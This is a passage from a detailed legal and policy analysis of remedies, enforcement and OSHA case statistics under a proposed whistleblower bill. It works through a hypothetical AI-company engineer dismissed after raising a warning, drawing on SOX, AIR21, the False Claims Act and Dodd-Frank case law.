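When returning to the job is unrealistic, a judge can award front pay, which covers future losses until the employee's career recovers. In *Hagman v. Washington Mutual Bank* (2006), a manager had physically threatened the employee, and managers still blamed her performance after the bank accepted OSHA's findings. The judge awarded her $642,941 instead of reinstatement, assuming her career would take ten years to recover.

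Federal courts have varied widely in the front pay they award. A New York judge awarded Perez, a SOX whistleblower, $2,706,585, enough to replace his earnings until retirement age, according to the National Law Review. A Virginia court refused any front pay in *Jones v. Southpeak Interactive* (2013) because the employee asked for five years' worth without evidence to support that period. An engineer who wanted front pay would therefore need evidence, probably from an expert, of what she could expect to earn elsewhere.

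The bill does not mention front pay, but "any other appropriate remedy" is broad enough to include it, and OSHA accepts it under AMLA. Front pay would probably not be doubled, because the bill doubles only back pay. It is also less secure at a startup that might fail. In *Kalkunte v. DVI Financial Services* (2009), the Administrative Review Board held that the employer's closure ended the employee's right to both back pay and front pay.

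### Twice the back pay

Back pay is what the employee would have earned from the employer, less what she earned elsewhere. Suppose the company paid the engineer $300,000 a year. After her dismissal on 1 April 2027, she spends 18 months without a permanent job, earns $100,000 from contract work, and then starts a new job at her old salary. She has lost $450,000 in salary, so her back pay is $350,000. The bill doubles that to $700,000, before interest.

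If a court doubled the lost salary before deducting her other earnings, she would get $800,000. The two methods always differ by the amount the employee earned elsewhere, because deducting before doubling subtracts those earnings twice.

| Method | Calculation | Award before interest |
|---|---|---|
| SOX | $450,000 − $100,000 | $350,000 |
| The bill, deducting first | ($450,000 − $100,000) × 2 | $700,000 |
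| The bill, doubling first | ($450,000 × 2) − $100,000 | $800,000 |

The False Claims Act, which protects people who report fraud against the government, also doubles back pay, and courts have disagreed about whether to deduct earnings from other work before or after doubling. In *Randolph Wilkins v. St. Louis Housing Authority* (2002), a security manager had lost $79,170 in wages and earned about $30,000 in another job. The trial court deducted those earnings first and awarded him $98,340. He argued for doubling first, which would have given him $128,340, but the Eighth Circuit refused, to avoid a windfall. Its concern came from an earlier case in which the employee had found a job that paid at least as well as the old one. If the engineer had found such a job the day after her dismissal, doubling first would give her $450,000 for 18 months in which she lost no pay.

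A Texas federal court examined the wording more closely in *Miniex v. Houston Housing Authority et al* (2019). It reasoned that "back pay" is a legal term for an employee's net loss. The False Claims Act also awards "interest on the back pay", and even a court that doubled back pay before making deductions had calculated that interest on the net amount. The term should have the same meaning in the neighboring phrase that doubles back pay.

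In *Mooney v. Americare*, a New York federal court had doubled the back pay before subtracting the employee's outside earnings. The National Law Review's *False Claims Act Whistleblower Obtains Favorable Rule on Double Back Pay* (2016) gives the court's reasons. Doubling first stops an employer from benefiting when the employee works hard to find another job, and from escaping the doubling by paying the undoubled amount just before judgment. The second concern is reasonable, since a company that paid the engineer $350,000 on the eve of judgment could claim that nothing was left to double. But a court could prevent this without doubling first, by treating the money as part payment of the award instead of as outside earnings.

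The bill's wording supports the $700,000 figure more clearly than the False Claims Act's does. The bill doubles the back pay "otherwise owed" to the employee, and the company would owe the engineer $350,000 without the doubling. OSHA's AMLA rule, which applies the same phrase, also takes outside earnings into account in calculating back pay.

Because earnings from a new job are deducted before back pay is doubled, the doubling is worth less in an industry where skilled people can often find work quickly. If the engineer had started an equally well-paid job after one month, she would have lost $25,000 and would receive $50,000. The large awards would go to people who stay out of work, perhaps because the company has blacklisted them. Health Law Weekly's *U.S. Court in Tennessee Doubles Backpay Award to Whistleblower* (2025) reports a total of $1.46 million for a former employee of a pathology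 laboratory.

The employee also has a duty to look for work. Wilkins asked for $198,667 in front pay and got $10,000, because the trial court found he had not done enough to reduce his future losses. After his second job ended, he had applied only to federal agencies in the St. Louis area. Karen Miniex, by contrast, testified that she had applied for 175 jobs. The engineer should keep a record of every application.

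Interest adds a smaller amount. OSHA uses the rate the Internal Revenue Service charges on underpaid taxes, generally the federal short-term rate plus three percentage points, and compounds it daily. If that rate stayed at 7% and the engineer's losses built up evenly, interest on $350,000 would come to about $25,500 by the end of 2028, when a Department judge might decide her case. The bill does not specify whether interest runs on the doubled amount. If it does, the interest would be about $51,000. The court in *Miniex* calculated interest before doubling, but the False Claims Act is clearer on this point. A federal court could also use a lower rate. The Department of Labor's digest describes a 2008 SOX case in which a Pennsylvania court used the rate for federal court judgments, which approximates the return on a risk-free investment.

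### Unvested shares

Many AI companies pay a large part of compensation in shares or stock options that vest, meaning the employee earns them in stages. Dismissal normally stops vesting. Suppose the engineer also had shares worth $800,000, vesting evenly over four years. She would have received $300,000 worth in the 18 months after her dismissal.

If those shares count as back pay, her back pay is $650,000, which doubles to $1.3 million. If a court treats them as compensatory damages instead, they are not doubled, and she gets $1 million. The bill does not specify which treatment applies. OSHA's AMLA rule lists bonuses, raises, and employer contributions to retirement and profit-sharing plans as examples of back pay. It does not mention shares, but they are pay in much the same sense.

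*Van Asdale v. International Game Technology* (2011) provides some support for counting lost stock options as back pay. A jury in this SOX case awarded one employee $955,597, apparently for lost options, after the judge's instructions included options in back pay. According to the employees, the company had waived any objection to this, and the court saw no reason for a new trial. The case shows that a jury can make such an award, but it is weak authority on how to calculate one.

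Proskauer's *Former Executive Secures $34.5 Million Settlement in Whistleblower Retaliation Case* describes a much larger claim, in which a former executive sued the energy company SunEdison and two subsidiaries under SOX for more than $35 million, including lost stock grants. A Maryland federal court found in his favor in January 2025, and the case settled immediately before the damages phase, so no court had to value the shares.

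Shares in a private AI company would be hard to value because they have no daily market price. The Board resolves uncertainty about back pay against the employer that retaliated. But in *Platone v. Atlantic Coast Airlines* (2004), a judge refused to compensate an airline employee for free flights, partly because their value was hard to determine. The engineer would have a stronger claim if she could show what investors had recently paid for the same shares.

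The valuation date could matter even more than the method. If the shares tripled in price between vesting and judgment, her $300,000 in shares would be worth $900,000, and the doubled award would rise from $600,000 to $1.8 million. The company would argue that she might have sold early. A judge could avoid some of this dispute by ordering the company to issue the shares, as another "appropriate remedy", but would then have to decide whether to double the number of shares.

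### Distress, reputation and legal costs

The bill's "compensatory damages" should cover emotional distress and harm to reputation. OSHA interprets the identical phrase in the Anti-Money Laundering Act to include distress, and three federal appeals courts have allowed distress damages under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, whose wording is less direct.

Awards vary greatly. The oilfield company Halliburton revealed that an employee was the source of a confidential complaint. An administrative law judge thought $1,000 was enough because the employee had lost no money, but the Board awarded $30,000 and the Fifth Circuit upheld that amount. In *Jones*, the trial judge cut a jury's distress award to $100,000 after comparing it with awards in similar cases, and the Fourth Circuit agreed.

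A jury awarded Charles Erhart, a junior auditor at BofI Federal Bank in California, $1 million for retaliation. It awarded him another $500,000 for defamation because the chief executive had called him incompetent. The bank said it dismissed him for failing to return from medical leave, but it produced no evidence that it had dismissed anyone else for that reason. The bank argued that the retaliation award was grossly excessive.

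In *Charles Matthew Erhart v. BofI Federal Bank* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld both awards but called the size of the $1 million award "a closer issue". Erhart testified that he vomited and had trouble breathing and sleeping, and his mother described his loss of confidence. The decision is not binding precedent, and the $1 million covered state claims as well as SOX, so the case does not prove that a SOX claim alone would support that amount.

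State law also preserved most of a verdict against Bio-Rad, which dismissed its general counsel in 2013 after he raised concerns. Willkie's *Federal court affirms bulk of whistleblower retaliation award on appeal* (2019) reports that he won $11 million at trial. The appeals court upheld about $8 million that rested on California public policy, threw out about $2.96 million awarded under Dodd-Frank, and sent the SOX claim back because of faulty jury instructions. Murray had only a SOX verdict against UBS and lost all of it. An AI employee in California would have good reason to add a state claim, since she need not then lose the whole award to an error in the federal part of the case.

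These cases suggest that a jury may award far more for distress than the Department does, although verdicts that attract attention are probably larger than usual. The chance of a larger award is one reason for the engineer to go to court.

Legal fees can exceed the rest of the award. The trial court in Erhart's case ordered the bank to pay $2.4 million for his lawyers, according to Proskauer's *CA District Court Upholds $1.5 Million Jury Verdict*. The prospect of such an order helps an employee with a strong case but modest losses find a lawyer.

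Neither SOX nor the bill provides for punitive damages, which are meant to punish the employer. Other appropriate relief is usually more practical. For example, a judge could order the company to remove criticism of the engineer's warning from her personnel file so that it does not damage her references. If she also won $100,000 for distress, her total would be about $825,000, including interest on the back pay before doubling but excluding legal fees and shares.

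### Preliminary reinstatement and the Exxon scientists

The engineer might need her salary long before anyone calculates that total. OSHA normally includes reinstatement in its preliminary order. The Supreme Court wrote of a similar rule for truck drivers in *Brock v. Roadway Express* (1987) that their protection "would lack practical effectiveness" without reinstatement during the review.

OSHA can instead order "economic reinstatement", in which the employer pays the employee's salary and benefits but does not let her return to work. An AI company worried about access to its models might prefer this, but neither side has a right to choose it.

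A preliminary order can achieve little when an employer ignores it, as Lindsey Gulden and Damian Burch found. They were Exxon Mobil scientists who evaluated the company's oil reserves in Texas and New Mexico. In 2019 they objected internally that Exxon's earnings statement had overvalued production there by about $20 billion. In September 2020 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed current and former employees, reported that Exxon had manipulated its projections. Exxon dismissed both scientists within three months, and they filed a SOX complaint in February 2021. *Lindsey Gulden v. Exxon Mobil Corp* (2024), the Third Circuit's decision, recounts these events.

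OSHA took 20 months to finish an investigation that AIR21 limits to 60 days. On 6 October 2022 it ordered Exxon to reinstate the scientists and pay them more than $800,000. According to the Labor Department's announcement, *US Department of Labor orders ExxonMobil to reinstate terminated employees*, Exxon said it dismissed one scientist for mishandling proprietary information and the other for having a "negative attitude", looking for other jobs and losing management's confidence. OSHA concluded that Exxon suspected the scientists of leaking to the newspaper.

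Exxon objected, which suspended the payments but not the reinstatement. It did not ask a judge to suspend the reinstatement, yet it did not take the scientists back. In December 2022, the scientists sued in federal district court in New Jersey to enforce the order. The court dismissed the suit on 19 April 2023, ruling that it had no jurisdiction to enforce a preliminary order.

They appealed. Meanwhile, their case inside the Department was still unfinished more than three years after they filed it. In June 2024 they used SOX's kick-out provision to take their retaliation claim to federal court, and the administrative law judge closed the agency case on 2 July. Exxon then argued that the appeal was moot because the order no longer existed.

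The Third Circuit agreed by two votes to one on 15 October 2024. It compared OSHA's order to a court's preliminary injunction, which ends when the lawsuit does. Exxon had ignored the order for more than 600 days, but the majority reasoned that the scientists ended the order when they chose to leave the agency process. The majority did not decide whether a court could have enforced the order while the agency case was open. It also vacated the 2023 ruling, so that ruling has no legal force.

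Judge Arianna Freeman dissented, reasoning that closing a case because an employee moves to court casts no doubt on OSHA's finding. She was not convinced that the order had lapsed, but she would still have ruled against the scientists because she thought Congress had not given courts the power to enforce preliminary orders.

### Whether a court can enforce the order

The dispute is about whether preliminary orders under AIR21 can be enforced in court. Paragraph (2) covers preliminary orders, and paragraph (3) covers final ones. Paragraphs (5) and (6) let the Secretary or the employee sue to enforce an order "issued under paragraph (3)", which employers read as limited to final orders. Freeman supported that reading by pointing out that OSHA issues a preliminary order on reasonable cause, without a hearing, while a final order requires a finding that the violation happened. The trucking law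 that AIR21 was modeled on expressly provides for enforcement of preliminary orders, so Congress knew how to authorize it.

The Department argued the opposite in the *Acting Secretary of Labor's Brief as Amicus Curiae in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellants* (2023). AIR21 says that an employer's objection "shall not operate to stay" reinstatement. If no court can enforce the order, an employer can get the same result as a stay by ignoring it. The Department also pointed out that a preliminary order must provide the relief that paragraph (3) prescribes, which connects the two kinds of order. The National Whistleblower Center warned in *NWC Submits Amicus Brief Defending Preliminary Reinstatement of Exxon Whistleblowers* (2023) that the district court's ruling would make the remedy "powerless".

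In reply, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) told the Third Circuit that an employer that refuses to reinstate an employee could owe more back pay if it lost, because an employee who is willing to return might not have to look for other work. The Chamber added that the employer might also have to pay for her attempts to enforce the order.

That argument is stronger under the bill than under SOX. Suppose OSHA ordered economic reinstatement for the engineer at $25,000 a month, she had no other income, and the company could not recover the money if it won. Obeying would cost the company $25,000 a month, win or lose. Under SOX, refusing would cost nothing if the company won and $25,000 a month if it lost, so before interest and legal fees it could never cost more than obeying. Under the bill, losing would cost $50,000 a month, so refusing would cost more on average than obeying if she had a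 better than even chance of winning. A rich company might still decide that keeping her out was worth the money.

District courts have split evenly on whether they can enforce these orders.

| Decision | Did the court enforce reinstatement? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| *Bechtel v. Competitive Technologies* (Connecticut, 2005) | Yes | The Second Circuit overturned it in 2006, without a majority on jurisdiction |
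| *Welch v. Cardinal Bankshares* (Virginia, 2006) | No | The ruling was later vacated |
| *Solis v. Tennessee Commerce Bancorp* (Tennessee, 2010) | Yes | The case reached the Sixth Circuit, which did not decide the question |
| *Gulden v. Exxon Mobil* (New Jersey, 2023) | No | The Third Circuit vacated it in 2024 |

Jones Day's *Immediate Reinstatement of Terminated Employees Under the Federal Whistleblower Statutes* (2010) describes *Solis*, in which the Secretary of Labor sued after a bank refused to take back George Fort, its former chief financial officer. The Tennessee court found that it had jurisdiction and that OSHA had treated the bank fairly.

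Workforce Bulletin's *New Jersey Federal District Court Judge Concludes It Lacks Subject Matter Jurisdiction* counts *Bechtel* as a Second Circuit ruling that courts lack the power to enforce preliminary reinstatement orders, but only one of the three judges took that view. Another declined to decide the question, and the third would have enforced the order. Proskauer reads the Third Circuit's decision as a sign that courts are unlikely to enforce preliminary orders. That prediction is reasonable, although it goes further than the decision. Employers have the better argument on the wording of paragraphs (5) and (6), even though their reading defeats much of the purpose of immediate reinstatement.

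The bill's cross-reference to AIR21 would make clear that an objection does not suspend reinstatement, but it would also incorporate the disputed enforcement paragraphs unchanged. Unless the sponsors added a reference to preliminary orders, a court in California would have to choose between the two readings of those paragraphs without a Ninth Circuit ruling.

Suppose that in late October 2027 OSHA ordered the company to reinstate her and the company refused. She could ask a court to enforce the order while her agency case stayed open, but it is uncertain whether the court would have the power to do so. If she took her whole claim to court on 29 November, she would probably lose the order when the Department closed its case. She could then ask the court for its own injunction, but she would have to show irreparable harm, and courts usually treat lost salary as harm that money can repair later.

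## How often employees win and what the figures measure

From FY2018 to FY2023, OSHA found merit in about 1% of the whistleblower cases it closed, and about 24% settled. Neither figure measures an employee's chance of winning.

### Outcomes from FY2018 to FY2023

OSHA publishes the outcomes of its cases under each law. The table below totals six years of these outcomes for all laws together, for the workplace safety law that produces most complaints, and for the three laws most similar to the bill.

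| Outcome | All laws | Section 11(c) | AIR21 | SOX | AMLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merit finding | 203 (1.1%) | 105 (0.8%) | 13 (2.7%) | 9 (1.1%) | 0 |
| Settled | 4,570 (24.0%) | 3,443 (26.6%) | 81 (16.7%) | 156 (19.4%) | 3 |
| Dismissed | 10,808 (56.9%) | 6,966 (53.8%) | 330 (68.2%) | 466 (58.0%) | 11 |
| Kick-out | 325 (1.7%) | 0 | 0 | 89 (11.1%) | 0 |
| Withdrawn | 3,097 (16.3%) | 2,443 (18.9%) | 60 (12.4%) | 83 (10.3%) | 7 |
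| Total | 19,003 | 12,957 | 484 | 803 | 21 |

OSHA's tables divide settlements into two types, and 124 of the 156 SOX settlements are the type called "settled other". OSHA defines these as settlements that resulted from referring the case to another authority, according to the trade publication Safety News Alert, so OSHA may have had little to do with most SOX settlements.

The all-laws column is a poor guide to the bill because 68% of it comes from Section 11(c). If OSHA dismisses a complaint under that law, the employee cannot get a hearing before an administrative law judge or sue, as the National Employment Law Project's *OSHA Must Protect COVID Whistleblowers Who File Retaliation Complaints* explains. Excluding those cases, OSHA found merit in 1.6% of determinations, while 18.6% settled and 5.4% went to court.

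SOX is the best guide because it has the same 180-day kick-out as the bill and enough cases to give meaningful percentages. AMLA's wording is closer to the bill's, but 21 determinations are too few. Even if one AMLA complaint in ten deserved a merit finding, there would be about a one-in-nine chance of seeing none among 21. AMLA's figures are more useful for showing how few people have used the law. OSHA docketed only 25 AMLA complaints in the law's first three fiscal years.

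SOX merit findings are so rare that one unusual year can change the average. OSHA's *Data and Statistics for FY16 to FY21* shows seven in FY2017, almost as many as in the next six years combined. Across all laws, merit findings fell from 44 in FY2018 to 23 in FY2023, even though OSHA closed more cases. The share of cases that settled barely changed, from 23.4% to 23.8%.

Outcomes under each whistleblower law are not public for years after FY2023. OSHA's statistics page still gives FY2023 as its latest year, and its entry in the federal data catalog, which OSHA modified in March 2026, links to the FY2023 tables.

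### How the denominator changes the rate

Employees' success rate in the same set of SOX cases can be 1% or 26%, depending on which outcomes count as success and which cases are included in the total.

| Counted as success | Divided by | SOX | All laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merit findings | All determinations | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Merit findings | Merit findings and dismissals | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Merit findings and settlements | All determinations | 20.5% | 25.1% |
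| Merit findings and settlements | Merit findings, settlements and dismissals | 26.1% | 30.6% |

Critics of OSHA tend to use the second row. The Center for Public Integrity (2011), for example, reported a SOX win rate of less than 2%, based on 21 merit findings and 1,211 dismissals between 2002 and May 2011. OSHA tends to use the third row, since its tables group merit findings with settlements under the heading "positive outcome for complainant".

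*Whistleblower Protection Program* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined whistleblower complaints that OSHA closed in FY2007. OSHA's database showed an outcome favorable to the employee in 390 of 1,864 complaints, or 21%. GAO found the settlement data unreliable, so its staff read the settlement documents themselves. They lowered the count to 355, or 19%, because some of the recorded settlements were really dismissals or withdrawals. The lower count still includes 25 complaints whose outcome GAO could not determine. Without them, the rate would be about 18%.

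For FY2007, GAO counted 42 favorable outcomes among 244 SOX complaints, or 17%, treating settlements as favorable. *Sarbanes-Oxley's Whistleblower Provisions*, by the law professor Richard Moberly (2012), reports that OSHA decided no SOX case for an employee that year. The success rate was therefore 17% if settlements count as successes and zero if only OSHA decisions do.

Whether a settlement is a success depends on its terms. Among the SOX agreements GAO read, 35 included payments, which averaged $133,575 and ranged from $5,000 to $775,000. The average under Section 11(c) was $5,288. At her salary of $300,000, the engineer would earn the SOX average in less than six months, although prices and salaries have risen since 2007. An employer may also pay to avoid legal costs or bad publicity even when the claim is weak.

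A merit finding does not guarantee that the employee receives anything. In FY2007, OSHA had 19 complaints with merit that did not settle. It sent 12 of them to the Department's lawyers, who took none to court, and all 12 were dismissed. OSHA's October 2022 order for the two Exxon scientists also counts as a merit finding, but Exxon never obeyed it.

The tables also leave out complaints that OSHA closed without opening a case. In FY2025, OSHA docketed only about 24% of the complaints it received. Screening has also varied by region. In FY2007, the five regions GAO visited screened out about 590 complaints and investigated 861. Two of them screened out more than they investigated, while another screened out 2 and investigated 73. Screening can change the success rate even if the same employees win. If 10 of 100 employees settle, an office that investigates every complaint has a rate of 10%,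 and one that first screens out 50 hopeless complaints has a rate of 20%.

OSHA's managers knew that their statistics were confusing. An internal review, *OSHA's Whistleblower Protection Program Review* (Lucero, Mahlum and Wulff, 2010), recommended counting merit findings separately from settlements and ensuring that staff did not record settlements as withdrawals. The published tables now separate the two outcomes. The review also recommended including screened-out complaints in OSHA's database, but the tables that break down cases by statute still omit them.

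### Why early SOX employees lost

The most detailed evidence on why employees lose comes from SOX's first years. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), Moberly collected OSHA's decisions on complaints filed between August 2002 and July 2005, and the administrative law judges' SOX decisions up to June 2006. He and his assistants read more than 700 decisions and recorded over 100 facts about each, including who won and why. Two coders working separately on the same 52 OSHA cases agreed on about 96% of the entries. The study covered every case, so its results have no sampling error.

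OSHA found for the employee in 13 of the 361 cases it decided, or 3.6%. Most of the losing employees never got a decision on whether their report had contributed to their dismissal. About two-thirds of the claims that lost at OSHA, and about 95% of those that lost before the judges, were rejected because the employee had missed a deadline or was not covered by the law. Judges often held, for example, that SOX did not protect employees of a public company's privately held subsidiary.

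The filing deadline matters most for the bill, which would restore SOX's original limit of 90 days. Among employees who lost, 18% of those before OSHA and a third of those before the judges had missed that deadline. Congress doubled it to 180 days in 2010, after Moberly recommended at least that long.

When OSHA did consider causation, it found for the employee in 10.7% of cases, while the judges did so in 55.6%. Moberly took this as a sign that OSHA was applying the burden of proof too strictly, and noted that its manual described the burden poorly at the time. The small number of cases before the judges weakens the comparison. They decided only six cases for employees, one by default, so 55.6% almost certainly means five wins in nine cases. Those nine had also survived every earlier legal objection and may have been unusually strong.

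These results are out of date in several respects. The Supreme Court extended SOX to employees of public companies' private contractors in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014). In *Reconstituted ARB Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Whistleblower Protections* (2012), Edward Ellis, a lawyer for employers, described newer decisions of the Administrative Review Board as more favorable to employees. OSHA has also rewritten its manual, but it finds merit in SOX complaints no more often than before.

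| Outcome at OSHA | 491 SOX complainants, 2002 to 2005 | 803 SOX determinations, FY2018 to FY2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Merit finding | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| Settled | 11.6% | 19.4% |
| Dismissed | 70.9% | 58.0% |
| Withdrawn | 14.7% | 10.3% |
| Kick-out | Not counted separately | 11.1% |

Of the cases OSHA decided, employees won 3.6% in the first period and 1.9% in the second. Moberly's later article gives 1.8% for 2002 to the end of 2011. Fewer cases now end in dismissal, and more employees settle. The comparison is rough because some of the early withdrawals were probably by employees on their way to court.

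### Before judges and in federal court

OSHA's tables don't track what happens to a complaint after OSHA decides it. If OSHA dismisses a complaint and a judge later rules for the employee, the tables still count it as a dismissal. The kick-out column probably also omits employees who leave for court during the hearing stage, because their cases already have an outcome. The SOX kick-out rate of 11.1% therefore probably understates how often employees go to court.

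Older studies suggest that these figures leave out a large group of employees who moved to federal court. GAO found that 21 of the 207 whistleblower cases judges closed in FY2007 had left for district court, and most court cases were brought under SOX. In Moberly's study of SOX alone, 45 of 230 employees at the hearing stage, about 20%, withdrew to file in federal court.

Employees did better before the judges than before OSHA, though the figures again depend on settlements. Of the 207 cases in GAO's group, 71 (34%) ended in a settlement or a decision for the employee. The share rises to 38% without the 21 cases that employees took to court, which GAO counted as dismissals. Employees did much worse when the judges decided the case. Moberly found that they won 6 of 93 SOX decisions, or 6.5%. At the Board, GAO found that four of 50 cases ended in the employee's favor, all four through settlements.

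Access to a judge is an advantage that employees lack under Section 11(c). Employees who lost under that law or two smaller ones could appeal only to a committee inside OSHA. The committee closed 69 appeals in FY2007, and none succeeded.

Good figures for SOX lawsuits are harder to find. The nearest comparison in Moberly's study is the 13% win rate for employees in federal employment cases filed between 1979 and 2000. That is twice the 6.5% win rate before agency judges, but it covers mostly discrimination, civil rights and family leave cases, which are decided under different legal tests. Lawyers also turn away weak cases before they reach court, whereas an employee can take a weak case to an agency judge without a lawyer. Murray and Erhart won jury verdicts under SOX, but their cases don't establish how often employees win.

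Settlement rates differ even more. Scholars estimate that over 60% of federal civil cases settle, compared with 18.3% of SOX cases at the hearing stage in Moberly's study. Part of that gap must also come from lawyers choosing better cases. Still, the cost of a lawsuit and its discovery process put pressure on an employer that a free investigation does not. If the engineer can find a lawyer, the chance of a settlement is probably a better reason to move to court than the chance of winning a verdict.

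### How well OSHA investigates

Outcome figures cannot show whether OSHA reached the right result. Auditors have tried to determine whether investigators took the steps their manual required, which is a narrower question.

The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Complainants Did Not Always Receive Appropriate Investigations Under the Whistleblower Protection Program* (2010) tested a sample of cases that OSHA had initially decided in the year to October 2009 under Section 11(c), SOX and the trucking law. That year, OSHA found merit in 2% of complaints under these laws, while 21% settled and 77% were dismissed or withdrawn. The auditors estimated that 80% of investigations had missed at least one of eight essential steps, with a margin of error from 72% to 87%.

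Some of the missing steps could easily have decided a case. In 23% of the investigations where the step applied, there was no evidence of a formal interview with the employee. In 38%, the investigator had not given her an adequate chance to answer the employer's defense. In 37%, the investigator had not tried to interview all of her relevant witnesses. If the engineer's company said it dismissed her for missing deadlines and nobody asked her about them, OSHA might accept a false explanation that one email could have disproved.

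The most common fault, found in 46% of cases, was that the investigator worked entirely by telephone and email. OSHA attributed this to its backlog and travel distances. The fault was less serious, since an investigator can learn a lot by telephone, but excluding it lowers the overall failure rate only to 74%.

Six months later, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2011) found similar faults in OSHA's handling of one employee's AIR21 complaints. OSHA had not properly documented why the aviation law applied, and it had dismissed one complaint without investigating it.

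The next national audit, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA Needs to Continue to Strengthen Its Whistleblower Protection Programs* (2015), was much better for OSHA. It estimated that 18% of reviews had missed at least one of seven essential steps, a figure OSHA disputed.

The improvement did not reach OSHA's San Francisco region, which includes California. In 2018, the US Office of Special Counsel, which handles disclosures by federal employees, forwarded a former OSHA investigator's allegations about the region. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Region IX Whistleblower Protection Program Complaints Were Not Complete or Timely* (2020) tested 75 investigations and found errors in 72. The former investigator had picked 15 of the 75 and probably chose bad ones. But even if all 15 had errors, at least 57 of the 60 that the auditors chose at random,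 or 95%, did too.

| Audit | Investigations tested | Where | Missed at least one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 172 | Philadelphia, Atlanta, Chicago and Denver regions | About 80% |
| 2015 | 132 | New York, Atlanta and Dallas regions | 18% |
| 2020 | 75 | San Francisco region, except one case | 96% |

The auditors warned that the three results are not statistically comparable, because the samples and methods differed. The faults counted under "at least one step" also varied greatly in importance. In the San Francisco region, 54 of the 75 cases had a fault in the supervisor's review and 40 had one in identifying or contacting witnesses. The auditors found a fault in contact with the employee in 37 cases, but the investigator had failed to get the details of her allegation in only two of them. OSHA accepted 59% of the errors and argued that another 26% did not matter because the case had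 settled or ended early. The auditors replied that those cases had been open for 20 months on average.

The auditors found no evidence that OSHA had favored employers or pressed investigators to close cases without investigating. They could not determine whether the missing steps had changed any outcomes, because nobody knew what the witnesses would have said. The region's investigators had about twice the national average caseload, which probably explains many of the gaps. The audit is a bad sign for AI employees in California, although it covered cases from FY2011 to FY2018 and does not prove that the same faults exist today.

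Another risk is that investigators may lack training on complex laws. Between a third and a half of those who answered GAO's survey had received no specific training on SOX and AIR21. Investigators could also lack training on a new AI law in its first years.

### What a low merit rate can show

According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Federal bureaucracy dismisses most Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower claims* (2010), defense lawyers argued that employees rarely won under SOX because their complaints were weak. Worker advocates and a lawmaker who had helped write the law's whistleblower provisions blamed the Labor Department for gutting those provisions.

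The defense lawyers' explanation is partly true. Filing is free, so an employee with a poor case loses little by trying, and some complainants in Moberly's study withdrew after admitting that they could not make out a basic case. But many SOX employees lost on deadlines and coverage, and those losses are weak evidence of whether the employer retaliated.

The strongest evidence for the advocates is that OSHA decided 488 SOX complaints in a row for employers between FY2006 and FY2008. If OSHA had kept finding for employees 3.6% of the time, they would have won 17 or 18 of those decisions. Luck cannot explain the difference, and it is hard to believe that complaints suddenly became so much worse. OSHA may have become stricter, as Moberly suggests in a later article describing its "administrative recalcitrance".

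A less damning explanation is that the merit rate may have fallen to zero because employers paid the employees with the best claims to settle. Settlements rose from 11.6% of SOX complaints in Moberly's first study to about 17% in GAO's figures for FY2007. Merit findings had been only 2.6% of all outcomes, so employers could have removed most of the likely winners by settling slightly more often. The two studies did not classify cases in exactly the same way, but a shift that small is plausible.

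Employees also keep bargaining after OSHA rules against them. In Moberly's first study, about 17% of the SOX cases that went to a judge after OSHA dismissed them apparently settled, and 41% were withdrawn. Some of those withdrawals led to lawsuits. The merit rate excludes all of these results, and they can't be reliably added up because the settlement amounts and court outcomes are mostly private or scattered.

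The merit rate therefore does not show whether OSHA decides cases correctly. The audits are better evidence of a problem, since auditors found missing interviews and unanswered defenses in case files. To measure how often OSHA decides wrongly, independent reviewers would have to reinvestigate a random sample of dismissed complaints while the witnesses could still be found.

The merit rate directly measures how often OSHA can order reinstatement. OSHA made nine SOX merit findings in six years, or one every eight months, across all the public companies in the country. If it closed 50 AI cases a year and they followed the SOX pattern, about 10 would settle, 29 would be dismissed, five or six would go to court and five would be withdrawn. OSHA would make a merit finding about once every two years. The engineer should prepare her case as though OSHA will not issue a preliminary order.

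### Whether the process deters retaliation

A law like the bill could succeed without anyone winning a case, if employers stopped punishing people who report. The number of complaints cannot show whether this has happened, because few employees would complain if they thought the law was useless, and few would need to if it deterred employers well. With good deterrence, a larger share of those who did complain might be mistaken about why they lost their jobs.

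Surveys measure retaliation more directly, but their results vary widely. Moberly's 2012 article cites one study in which 6% of internal auditors suffered reprisals and another in which 82% of employees who exposed corporate fraud did. Auditors report problems as part of their job, while the employees in the second study had exposed major frauds. An AI company's security testers may be more like the auditors, and an employee who takes a warning to Congress more like the people who exposed fraud.

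In surveys taken after SOX passed, the Ethics Resource Center, a research group, found that the share of employees who said they had suffered retaliation after reporting misconduct rose from 12% in 2007 to 22% in 2011. The surveys covered many kinds of workplace and misconduct, so the increase does not show that SOX failed. Retaliation might have risen even faster without the law, or employees might have become more willing to call their treatment retaliation.

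The evidence on reporting is mixed too. Employee tips exposed about 26% of the frauds in a 2002 survey of fraud cases and about 20% in the 2010 edition. Yet other surveys and experiments with hypothetical cases suggest that the hotlines and ethics codes that spread after SOX may make people more willing to report. Moberly considers the evidence inconclusive. None of these studies compares similar employees with and without SOX's protection, which a test of the law would require.

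Before the 2008 financial crisis, many employees may have given the warnings that SOX was meant to encourage, only for their employers to ignore them. An investigative reporter found more than 60 former employees of 20 financial institutions who said they had reported mortgage fraud inside their companies before the crash. Their accounts are allegations, and they are not a typical group, because he found them by searching court and agency records for retaliation claims.

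## Other designs and changes to the bill

The Dodd-Frank Act, the False Claims Act and SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, would let the engineer skip the Labor Department and take a retaliation claim straight to court. They also give her much longer than 90 days to act, but none clearly protects the warning she gave her manager.

### Laws that let an employee sue at once

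Dodd-Frank protects people who report securities violations, but only if they report them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, reported suspected violations to senior management and lost his job before he had told the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not cover him. Bio-Rad's former general counsel lost $2.96 million of his award because of the same rule.

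The engineer told only her manager, so she would lose too. If she had also written to the SEC in March 2027 that the company was misleading investors about its security, she could sue in federal court as soon as it dismissed her. The bill's time limits for court actions match Dodd-Frank's, so on the safer reading she would have until 1 April 2030 to sue. She could win reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs, but no damages for distress. Requiring a report to the SEC suits securities fraud better than AI safety, where the manager may be the person who can close the accounts the same day.

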